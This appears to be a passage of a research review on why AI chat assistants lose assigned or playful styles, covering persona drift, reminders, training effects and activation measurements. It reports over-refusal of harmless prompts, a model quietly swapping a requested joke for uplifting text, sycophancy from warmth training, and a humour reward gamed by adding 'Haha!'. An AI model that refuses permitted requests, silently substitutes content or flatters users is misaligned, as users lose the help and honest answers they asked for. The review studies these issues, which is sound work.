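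An experimenter could separate the two causes by keeping the tasks the same and rewriting the model's plain answers in Gaston's voice. If the next reply sounded like Gaston again, the plain answers would explain much of the loss of style. If not, the tasks or the length of the conversation would be more likely causes.

Neither cause easily explains Gerald's third turn. It came early in the conversation and involved no real task, although the model could have treated the message about the ficus as one.

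### When the prompt disappears

A persona sometimes disappears because the model no longer has the text that defined it. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated one such case in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* Paul was a continuously running personal agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, Paul's user greeted it on the chat service Discord. The agent referred to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could send messages on Discord. After the user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", it appeared to become Paul again.

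The model stopped acting as Paul because the software supplied the persona in the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model still had the conversation, including everything it had said as Paul, but not the instruction to be Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats had weakened the persona. But the model kept the persona in all 46 trials that included it in the system prompt, one of which was an exact replay of the original conversation.

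Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. None of 20 sessions failed when the software sent the persona with every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it sent the persona only at the start. The number of heartbeats made little difference. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, as did all ten with fifteen. Gradual fading would have produced more failures as the heartbeats accumulated.

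In another 20 sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human conversation full of details about the persona. The model continued as Paul in all 20, even though the prompt was missing. A lively conversation can evidently keep a persona going for at least one more turn, while a single automatic message can end it. The messages differed in both sender and content, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

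Restoring the prompt brought Paul back in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it. Arguing with the model, using the correction that had worked on Discord, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one of 18 apparently recovered agents answered primarily as Paul, and the other 17 identified themselves as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the prompt answered primarily as Paul. A model that resumes its banter after a reminder may likewise have regained the playful tone without returning to its assigned role.

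These experiments used one model and tested identity, so they don't show whether the results apply to humour. However, users of OpenClaw, the agent software that Paul ran on, later reported the same fault in other agents, and its developers fixed it by sending the persona every turn.

The user created the role of Gerald's campaign manager in the chat, so no system prompt will restore it. The human conversations about Paul suggest that conversation alone can sustain a role if there is enough of it. Gerald's owner had supplied only a few lines, so the role may be fragile even though the model can still read all of them.

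### Coding sessions that make models less guarded

Long conversations can also move a model away from its default. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a real coding session with 1,242 user turns and copied it at 12 points. They gave each copy to a model and asked it unrelated questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely the replies kept to the usual assistant register.

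After the coding session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower. A model that said it had no preference after the filler might choose Python after the coding session and praise its quick feedback. Scores on simple factual questions, such as what 7 times 8 is, barely changed. Ding and colleagues call the drop in scores drift, but many people who find chat assistants guarded would welcome it.

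Session length doesn't seem to have caused the change. In a larger set of 57 sessions from 29 people, the change was already present at the first point measured and declined slightly afterwards. Sessions on unrelated work had about the same effect, so the model wasn't responding to one project. The effect also persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long session with a shorter version.

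The size of the change is less certain. In the larger set, the main judge's scores showed Claude Sonnet 5 moving 0.165 points away from the assistant register, while another judge's showed it moving 0.116 points toward it. The judges agreed more closely on how the models ranked by amount of movement. The comparison of 23 models also relied on a single session, in which Claude had written the assistant's side. Other companies' models may have been imitating Claude's informal manner, and might have changed less if they had written that side themselves.

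Newer models vary just as widely. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 moved by 1.20 points, the most of any model in the larger set. Claude Fable 5.1 moved by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

### Why both directions are possible

Assigned styles drift towards the model's default style, while a model with no persona drifts away from it, partly because the tests start from different points. A model with a sarcastic persona starts far from the default and can move towards it, but a model with no persona starts at the default, so any change takes it further away.

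The two studies also use different defaults for comparison. Reani and colleagues compare a sarcastic reply at turn 90 with what the same model writes at turn 90 of the same script without a persona. Ding and colleagues compare a reply after a coding session with one after filler, which is closer to the start of a new chat. A model's ordinary manner can change over a long conversation, so its replies with a persona could become more like its replies without one while both moved away from how it writes at the start.

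Both results could come from a tendency of the model to adopt whatever manner seems to fit the conversation so far. After a hundred serious questions about money, plain advice fits better, so the mockery fades. After hours of shared debugging in which the assistant has already expressed opinions about code, it fits better to act like a colleague who has opinions, so the disclaimers fade too. If this is right, a long exchange of jokes should keep a model playful or even make it more so. An easy test would be to run the same persona with users who joke back and users who don't.

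Conversations between two models offer some support, because they show how much a partner can influence a model's style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, it settled into a style that was recognisable across topics. When it debated a different model, it usually moved partway towards its partner's style.

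Ko and Geiping measured this by converting each final reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. On their scale, 0 means a model ended where it would have if it had talked to a copy of itself, and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, as GPT-5.2 did in the long Russian chat, and its partners began to do so more often too.

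A model that drifts from its assigned style doesn't always end up sounding like a polite assistant. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's finding that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to sparse, symbolic messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state. Lu and colleagues measured drift inside the network and also found that it depended on the kind of conversation. These findings don't establish how a person's jokes affect a model, because debates between models don't include a user with wishes of their own. But some models evidently yield to a conversation partner more than others, which could be one reason a running joke lasts longer with one assistant than with another.

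### Reminders, and what they should contain

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. Leins and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The conversations lasted 28 turns, half of them the friend's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

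The researchers sent reminders either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved too far from its starting level. Each reminder was either the full persona or the two-sentence version. In another setup, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the starting level and wrote a short instruction about what to correct.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Slowing of later decline |
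|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the turns after the eighth, when reminders could begin to have an effect. All the reminders helped, but none stopped the decline. Reminders triggered by signs of drift had no clear advantage over those on a fixed schedule, partly because the system could respond only after drift had occurred.

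The effect of a general reminder also wore off quickly. Each reminder was available to the model for only one reply. With the scheduled full persona, the average score rose by 0.82 points across intervals that contained a reminder and fell by 5.19 across those that didn't, though the intervals without one included the steep early decline, which exaggerates the difference. This pattern is consistent with the persona needing to be close to the latest message, and is some evidence against the idea that one good reminder can reset a conversation.

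The specific correction did much better, but the test was biased towards it because the model that wrote the corrections used the same list of symptoms as the judges. Some of the decline may also have been natural, since a student who has already described losing her homework and missing half a lesson has fewer symptoms left to mention by turn 28. A correction that prompts her to show more symptoms would improve the score without necessarily making her more believable.

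Still, the result makes sense, because a model told to "be playful" may not recognise that a list of speech tips violates that instruction. The supervised version of GPT-3.5 in the small-talk study also improved after receiving comments on specific faults.

Ding and colleagues tested the opposite kind of reminder, which pushed the model towards an assistant register. One told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gave a short example of a terse reply. In a test on Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the average score for assistant register from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Unrelated exchanges with the same structure, such as a request to convert kilometres to metres, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. Part of the effect therefore came from any brief, orderly interruption. The rest came from the text of the reminder, as one would expect, since it nearly dictates the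 answer to a question about favourite programming languages.

This reminder lasted much longer than those in the student conversations. Its effect was still strong about 100 messages later, perhaps because it stayed in the conversation and moved the model towards its trained default. On four Claude models, it worked better as a recent exchange in the chat than as part of the system prompt. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 3.00 with the reminder in a recent exchange and 2.57 with it in the system prompt.

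Someone who wants to keep a joke going therefore has reason to be wary of reminders in general, including those that companies insert. Even a request to convert kilometres to metres might bring back some of the assistant's guarded manner.

Users can also remind the assistant of the style themselves, since their latest message is already in a good position. Gerald's owner could write "be funny again", which resembles the two-sentence reminder. The students' results suggest that pointing out what is missing would work better, with a message such as "You're still his campaign manager, and you haven't told me how we beat the ficus."

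## Experiments on how training changes style

The scripted conversations showed that assigned styles drift back towards a default, but they used only finished assistants, so they couldn't show where the default came from. Meta and Google release the base models behind some of their assistants, so researchers can compare each base model with its tuned version.

### Base models and their tuned versions

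In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including podcast transcripts, television scripts and academic articles. They asked each model for 500 more words in the same style and tone, then compared the result with what the human author had written next, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

The two Llama 3 base models used most of these features about as often as people did. Their tuned versions, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, wrote dense prose full of nouns even when the sample was informal. They used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o used the word "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. Larger models wrote in much the same style as smaller ones, so greater ability doesn't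 seem to remove these differences. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI*, Reinhart describes the difference between human and model writing as one of register, meaning that people adapt how they write to the situation and models don't necessarily do so.

The test suited the base models because they learn to continue documents. The tuned Llama models sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text". Base models also have faults that would ruin a conversation; one repeated the name Deborah 308 times in a single document.

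In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 likewise came closest to human writing overall. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, when simply continuing text, did very well at one temperature (the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words) and very badly at another. Some apparent effects of training may therefore depend on how researchers sample the text.

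Dialogue is closer to the situation that users complain about. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took conversations from films, radio interviews and a collection of everyday dialogues, and had models take over one of the speakers after at least five turns. They tested base and tuned versions of eight Llama and Gemma models. To compare the length of each reply with the message before it, they used this score:

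similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two lengths. If Gerald's owner writes 12 words and the model answers with 36, the score is 1 − 24/48, or 0.5. A 12-word answer would score 1. The researchers also applied the formula to function words and counted new words and repeated names.

Tuned models generally matched the previous message less closely than base models did, especially in the Gemma family. This fits the complaint that assistants stick to their own manner. However, the base models often matched it more closely than the real speakers had, so tuning often made the models more like people in this respect. Names were an exception, because tuned models repeated them more than people did. A tuned model might therefore repeat a pet's name in every reply but still write long replies to a user who writes short messages.

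The two comparisons reach different conclusions about whether tuning makes a model less human, but both show that a tuned model follows the style of the text it is given less closely than its base model does.

### How a taste for the familiar compounds

Preference training is one possible cause. For a given message, it looks for a set of probabilities π(y), one for each possible reply y, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

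Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The reward r(y) is how highly judges rate the reply, and π₀(y) is the reply's probability under the starting model. The second term penalizes moving away from that model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. That requires r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) to have the same value for every reply. Rearranging gives:

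π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If judges rate two replies equally, training leaves the odds between them unchanged.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, then suppose that judges also favour familiar text. They split the reward into the reply's real quality, q(y), and a bonus for being probable:

r(y) = q(y) + α · log π₀(y)

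The weight α measures the strength of the typicality bias. Because exp((α/β) · log π₀(y)) is the same as π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, the solution becomes:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives the message about the ficus a stock reply with probability 0.6 and an equally good but unusual reply with probability 0.1, so the odds are 6 to 1 in favor of the stock reply. If α equals β, the power is 2, so the new odds are 6² to 1, or 36 to 1. Considering only these two replies, the unusual one's chance falls from one in seven to one in 37. It would need a quality advantage of about 3.6β to become as likely as the stock reply, twice what it would need without the bias.

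The effect matters most when many replies are about equally good, because familiarity then breaks the tie. Such ties are common in playful conversation and rarer in arithmetic, where a wrong answer loses far more on quality than it gains by sounding familiar. A larger β weakens the effect by keeping the model closer to where it started.

### Evidence for the bias, and for when variety disappears

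Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of model replies. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

Even when two replies were equally correct, the more probable one may have been clearer, so part of α may reflect a sensible preference for clarity. These values also can't be used directly in the formula above, because the researchers measured log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. Finally, the raters were judging helpfulness, whereas the models that rated Oogiri answers for Sakabe and colleagues gave higher scores to novel answers.

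The derivation predicts that variety will fall during preference training. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tulu 3, a family of models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with snapshots available from successive stages of training. They had each snapshot continue the same poems many times and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning, on a scale up to 100%.

| Stage | Variety of the poems |
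|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After imitating sample conversations | 20.8% |
| After preference training | 10.8% |

Preference training roughly halved the variety, as predicted. But imitation training had already more than halved it before any judge compared replies, so typicality bias in the ratings can explain only part of the loss.

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), imitation has no built-in tendency to reduce variety, and depending on the model and the data, it can even leave a model too varied. The particular conversations that Tulu imitated are therefore a likely cause of its reduced variety.

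However, variety is only a rough measure of engagement. A model that joins every game in the same way could still be fun to play with, at least for the first few games.

### Asking for several replies at once

Changing the prompt can sometimes recover lost variety. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, cites a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but gives a typical range when asked for a range of jokes. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. In a variant, the user asks only for replies with a probability below 0.10.

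This made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from an ordinary request. On the Tulu model, it kept the variety of poems at around 30% after preference training, about two-thirds of the base model's level. The model could evidently still write unusual poems but rarely did in response to an ordinary request.

Verbalized sampling may help mainly because it asks for several answers, rather than because it asks for their probabilities. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were, from 1 to 4, ordinary requests scored 1.83, verbalized sampling 3.01, and asking for five jokes without probabilities 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for questions with many correct answers. Over 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for many answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. With the instructions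 in the system prompt, as in the original method, it covered 76.3% without probabilities and 77.6% with them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method in dialogue. One model played a person while another tried to persuade that person to donate to Save the Children. At each turn, the model playing the person wrote several possible replies, and the software picked one at random, in some versions weighted by the probabilities the model had stated. The simulated donations were closer to real people's than with ordinary prompting, and the characters resisted more and changed their minds more often. Their sentences were still more complicated than real people's.

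A user who asks for five drafts with probabilities has to interrupt the game to choose one. A company could avoid this by having the model draft five replies to the ficus message out of sight and sending one. If that reply is chosen at random, it may be worse than the most probable one, and there is no way to tell until someone reads it.

### Jokes that need a set-up

Judges who compare single replies may also miss how a reply helps the other person continue the joke. The campaign manager's question about accepting water from a property developer is only mildly funny by itself, but it leads Gerald's owner to confess, in the next message, to an incident with a landscaping firm.

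As an invented example, suppose a judge scores that question 3 out of 5 and a finished pun 4. The user has little to say after the pun, so the next exchange scores 1, while the exchange after the question scores 5. A judge who sees only the first reply prefers the pun, but the question has the higher average over both exchanges, 4 to 2.5. A good judge might recognise a promising question straight away, but training on single replies gives the model no direct credit for what happens next. *Open Character Training* notes that many training methods and datasets still cover only single turns.

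Larson's experiment used a reward that averaged the scores of every reply in a ten-turn conversation and favoured the conversations that did best among several attempts. A question can therefore be rewarded for leading to a laugh three turns later. But all the replies in a successful conversation share the credit, including the dull ones, so the model gets little information about which reply helped. Larson didn't test a more precise way of assigning credit.

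### Rewarding laughter in office banter

Developers could also reward unusual replies directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that keep rare but good replies as training examples or reward novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. But a measure of surprise can mistake nonsense for wit. Larson tested a filter meant to accept replies that departed from the expected continuation but still made sense as a twist. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled at random. Adding a fluency check screened out the nonsense but also some of the witty replies, and Larson used neither version in training.

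The experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to be good-humoured while working. The model shared office tasks, such as sorting a supply closet, with another model that sometimes teased it, complained or pointed out something odd. The instructions called for a natural reply of one or two sentences and didn't mention humour, so the model had to notice opportunities for it on its own. This setup is closer to Gerald's case than a request for a joke would be.

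A third model served as the audience, and after each reply Larson measured the probability that its next words would begin with laughter. The reward combined this humour score with scores for staying on topic, avoiding repetition and avoiding unwanted formatting.

Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised the audience model's laughter score by 6.36 nats on average. Nats measure probability on a logarithmic scale, and an increase of this size multiplies a probability by about 580. The model had presumably learned that laughter follows laughter. An uncorrected reward of this kind would probably favour the jolly reply about the ficus, which opens with "Ha", over the deadpan one.

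Laughter from the work partner also raised the score for the trained model's next reply, whether or not that reply was funny. Larson therefore removed laughter from both speakers' messages in the copy that the audience model read. This almost eliminated the advantage of "Haha!", although it missed a few emoji and the emoticon "xD". The trained model hardly ever used these, so they can't explain its results.

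With the corrected audience, the combined score rose from 0.652 to 0.742 over 1,000 test conversations. The humour part rose by only 0.0092, below the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. Two repeats with new conversations gave increases of 0.0148 and 0.0086.

The logarithmic scale runs from 0, for a laughter probability of about one in a hundred million, to 1, for certainty, and covers 18.4 nats. A gain of 0.0092 is therefore about 0.17 nats, which makes laughter roughly 18% more likely. Reaching the target would have required making it about 32% more likely. A single "Haha!" had raised the score nearly forty times as much as all the training did.

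Most of the improvement in the combined score came from tidier replies rather than better jokes. A conversation scored zero if any reply contained faults such as Chinese characters or text between asterisks, and the number of zeros fell from 184 to 110. The same could easily happen when a company trains a model, since such faults are much easier to detect than wit.

Humour may still be trainable. Larson used one model and fairly short training runs, and nobody rated whether the finished model was funnier. The audience model may also have been a poor measure of humour. Larson tried another scorer, trained on people's ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions, and its rankings tended to be the opposite of the audience model's, so at least one of the two was a poor measure of humour in conversation.

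### What warmth costs

Warmth is much easier to train than wit, and training it has side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chats to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the new versions.

On questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The warm models seem to have become less likely to contradict people. They hadn't simply become less capable, since most of them did as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

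As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The effect on these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on rewritten replies doesn't in itself make a model less accurate. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also caused errors, but fewer and less consistently than training for warmth did.

A developer who has seen these results, or who remembers the flattering GPT-4o update, has a reason to limit an assistant's warmth. But warmth in the experiment included empathy, informal language and validation of what the user says, and play needs little validation. The experiment didn't test whether training for playfulness would also reduce accuracy. A company that trains warmth and playfulness as a single trait may cut back both when only one causes trouble.

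The drawbacks of training for warmth may also depend on the training examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that such training makes models easier to trick into producing harmful content. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakness when they made harmful requests without tricks. As a remedy, Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that disagreeable users received warm, calming replies, which gave the model examples of staying friendly without giving in.

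### Training a character that lasts

*Open Character Training* shows that preference training can also push a model away from the default assistant style. It covers 11 personas, including the humorous one and a sarcastic one. For each persona, a larger model answered a set of prompts in character, and the model in training answered the same prompts in its usual style. The training then treated the in-character answer as the better one in every pair.

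Still in character, the model next wrote 12,000 texts about itself or conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those. They did all these steps with three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

The first experiment tested how well the characters lasted by telling models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models given a persona only in the system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Models trained on a character kept it more often, as if it had become their natural manner.

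Another test is more relevant to the list of speech tips. The original, untrained model wrote the first reply in a plain style, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. A classifier then guessed which of the 11 personas had written that second reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of each persona's replies that it found.

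| Model | In-character answers only | With the self-written texts added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Fully trained characters usually still showed in the reply when the conversation already contained a flat one. In the long conversations with Gaston and the other fictional characters, the persona probably faded partly because plain answers accumulated, and this kind of training might slow that process. However, the test covered only one reply after one plain turn, not after a hundred, and the scores are averages over all 11 personas, so humour could be more fragile than they suggest.

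The same experiments provide evidence for character design as an explanation. Before training, the three companies' models differed in manner. Qwen tended to be formal and methodical, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after they were all trained in the same loving persona. Developers can evidently replace a model's default manner, at least in small models.

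An assistant that always joked would annoy some people. The humorous persona's traits include finding ways to bring levity even to "serious or complex topics", which some users would not want when they ask for help with a tax return. A model that jokes only when the user does would need examples of both joking and serious replies, but these personas were meant to stay the same whatever the user wanted.

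### Refusals of harmless requests

Current models rarely refuse harmless requests on older tests, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). This suggests that training has not made them cautious about almost everything. They still refuse some harmless requests on harder tests. Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

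Most of those failures came from a separate filter run by the provider, which blocked 17.4% of the prompts. The model itself refused another 6.2%. Changing the model's character would not affect the filter. The filter also can't explain a reply that lists speech tips, because it blocks messages rather than writing them, so the two faults need different explanations.

Refusals are also fairly consistent. The researchers took harmless prompts that a model had refused and tried each one four more times. Opus 5 gave a mixture of refusals and answers on only 30 of 354 such prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 of 568. Retrying therefore rarely helps when the prompt itself triggers the refusal. Grush's story about aliens did go through on a second attempt, but that was in a new conversation, which suggests that the earlier exchange had contributed to the refusal.

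*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tests how models handle jokes about sensitive groups by asking for a brief, harmless joke about the spending habits of people with a given identity. It separates open refusals from two milder responses. In one, the model declines and suggests another kind of humour. In the other, it writes something uplifting instead of the joke without mentioning the change. A user would probably call that last response guarded, although an ordinary refusal test could count it as an answer.

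Training against refusals could miss the problem in the same way. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates replies from 1 (a direct answer with practical content) to 5 (a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation). For harmless prompts, its training reward averages a helpfulness score with a judgement of whether the reply is a refusal. The list of speech tips would get a 1, since it is direct and practical and refuses nothing. It might also score well on helpfulness if the scorer took the message about Gerald's candidacy for a real request.

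A better test of caution would compare how the model responds to two games, debating the ficus and plotting to poison it, and would score engagement as well as refusals. If the model gave speech tips in both games, its helpfulness training would be a more likely cause than caution.

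## Measurements inside the network

Comparing replies can narrow down why an assistant sounds flat, but it can't show what changed inside the network. For every token a language model processes, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Some directions among these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts, such as sadness or playfulness. Researchers at Anthropic used such directions to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, and found that post-training had lowered the activation of "playful" more than that of almost any other concept they measured.

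### Finding a direction for "playful"

An activation vector is a direction of this kind, written as a list of numbers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found one for each of 171 emotion words. They first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about a playful character had to show the feeling through what the character did, said and thought.

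The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the activations. They averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then they averaged the results for all 1,200 stories about the same emotion.

The average for playful stories also reflects things that have nothing to do with playfulness, such as being a short piece of fiction. Subtracting the average over all the emotions removes what the stories have in common:

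v = m(playful) − m(all)

Some unrelated variation remained. The researchers therefore recorded activations for emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which these varied (enough to account for half the variation), and removed those directions from every vector:

v′ = v − Σ (v · p) p

The sum runs over the neutral directions p, each of length 1, and v · p is how far v extends along p.

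Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (5, 3) for playful stories and (4, 1) for all stories. The difference is (1, 2). If neutral dialogues vary only in the first number, removing that direction leaves the vector (0, 2). The researchers measure how well a new activation matches this vector by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For an activation of (3, 4), the cosine is 8 / (2 × 5), or 0.8.

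A direction can track a concept without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers add a vector in that direction to the model's activations as it runs, a method called steering. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked how an unspecified man felt, the model answered "frustrated and defeated". With the "happy" vector added, it answered "absolutely elated and joyful!" In another test, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

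These tests show that several of the vectors influence the model's behavior. None of the steered replies printed in the study uses the "playful" vector, so it is a reasonable guess, based on the others, that it has an influence too. "Playful" seems to be distinct from happiness. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups by similarity, "playful" and "amused" formed their own group, apart from 20 joyful concepts such as "cheerful".

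The vectors may also capture less than their names suggest. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averaging these was enough to identify the emotions in new stories, even when the stories never named them. One of Anthropic's stories about desperation is about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, and many of the words for such events often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text.

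Word associations don't explain the steering results as easily, or an experiment that varied only the dose in a user's message about feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the "terrified" reading in the later layers.

### Claude before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues gave the base model and the finished model the same prompts and compared readings taken at the colon after "Assistant", immediately before the reply. In a separate test with eight prompts, readings at this colon predicted those in the reply (r = 0.87) better than readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). Readings at the colon are therefore an early sign of a reply's emotional tone.

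The table gives the average cosine for some of the 171 concepts. Rounding accounts for small discrepancies in the last column.

| Concept | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.0136 | 0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| Reflective | −0.0038 | 0.0261 | +0.0299 |
| Serene | 0.0186 | 0.0409 | +0.0223 |
| Nervous | −0.0087 | 0.0031 | +0.0118 |
| Loving | 0.0276 | 0.0333 | +0.0057 |
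| Indifferent | 0.0045 | −0.0106 | −0.0151 |
| Amused | −0.0026 | −0.0268 | −0.0242 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.0058 | −0.0214 | −0.0272 |
| Playful | −0.0024 | −0.0304 | −0.0279 |
| Spiteful | −0.0055 | −0.0359 | −0.0304 |

"Playful" fell by 0.0279, and only "spiteful" fell further. That fall is about three-tenths of the range of readings after post-training, which ran from −0.0441 for "impatient" to 0.0495 for "empathetic" on a scale from −1 to 1. How much difference it makes to someone reading the replies is unknown.

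Sofroniew and colleagues describe an overall shift towards less positive and less intense emotions, but with many exceptions. Pleasant emotions such as "serene" and "thankful" rose, as did tense ones such as "nervous" and "stressed". "Indifferent" and "sleepy" fell, which doesn't fit the idea that training caused a uniform drop in intensity.

Most of the prompts were poorly suited to joking, and many described emotionally charged or psychologically difficult situations. In one, a user who has stopped talking to most people asks the model not to tell them to spend less time with it. In another, the user asks how Claude feels about the possibility that Anthropic will retire it. Less playfulness is probably an improvement in such conversations. However, the study also included neutral questions, and the changes on those followed nearly the same pattern (r = 0.90), though they were somewhat smaller.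 The shift could therefore extend to playful conversations, but none of the prompts quoted in the study is a joke.

A lower "playful" reading evidently doesn't have to produce the default assistant register, which complicates the link to users' complaints. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model replied that it was "just an AI that tries to be helpful and respectful", while the finished model said that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Asked about being retired, the base model said that Anthropic had created it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that it had no personal desires. The finished model described "something unsettling about obsolescence" and compared it with human death. The finished model's replies are gloomier, but most people would call the base model's more robotic.

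Both versions also ranked aimless chat low when choosing between activities. In the finished model, "have a conversation with no task or purpose" had an Elo score of 1387, between formatting data into tables (1374) and tedious work such as data entry (1404). The base model ranked it below both, so post-training doesn't seem to have created this preference. Brainstorming wild ideas scored far higher in both versions. Perhaps a model with these preferences takes up invention more readily when someone presents it as a task, but choosing between two short descriptions is very different from joining in a playful conversation.

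### What could have caused the shift

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training steered the assistant away from both gushing flattery and defensive hostility, towards a more measured manner. That would explain why "playful" and "spiteful" both fell, and it would support the idea that deliberate character design is a cause of the guarded manner. But they compared only the beginning and end of post-training, without intermediate snapshots like those of Tulu, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the change.

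The method also depends on the assumption that the vectors mean the same thing in both models, since the researchers made them with the finished model and used them to measure the base model too. The two models' readings correlate at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on charged ones, which supports the assumption, but part of the apparent change could still come from a change in how the network represents playfulness.

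The comparison covers only one model, which Anthropic has since replaced. The people who found GPT-5 cold were talking to another company's model, trained on different data. Nobody has taken these measurements, even in Claude, during a conversation where a user complained that a joke had fallen flat.

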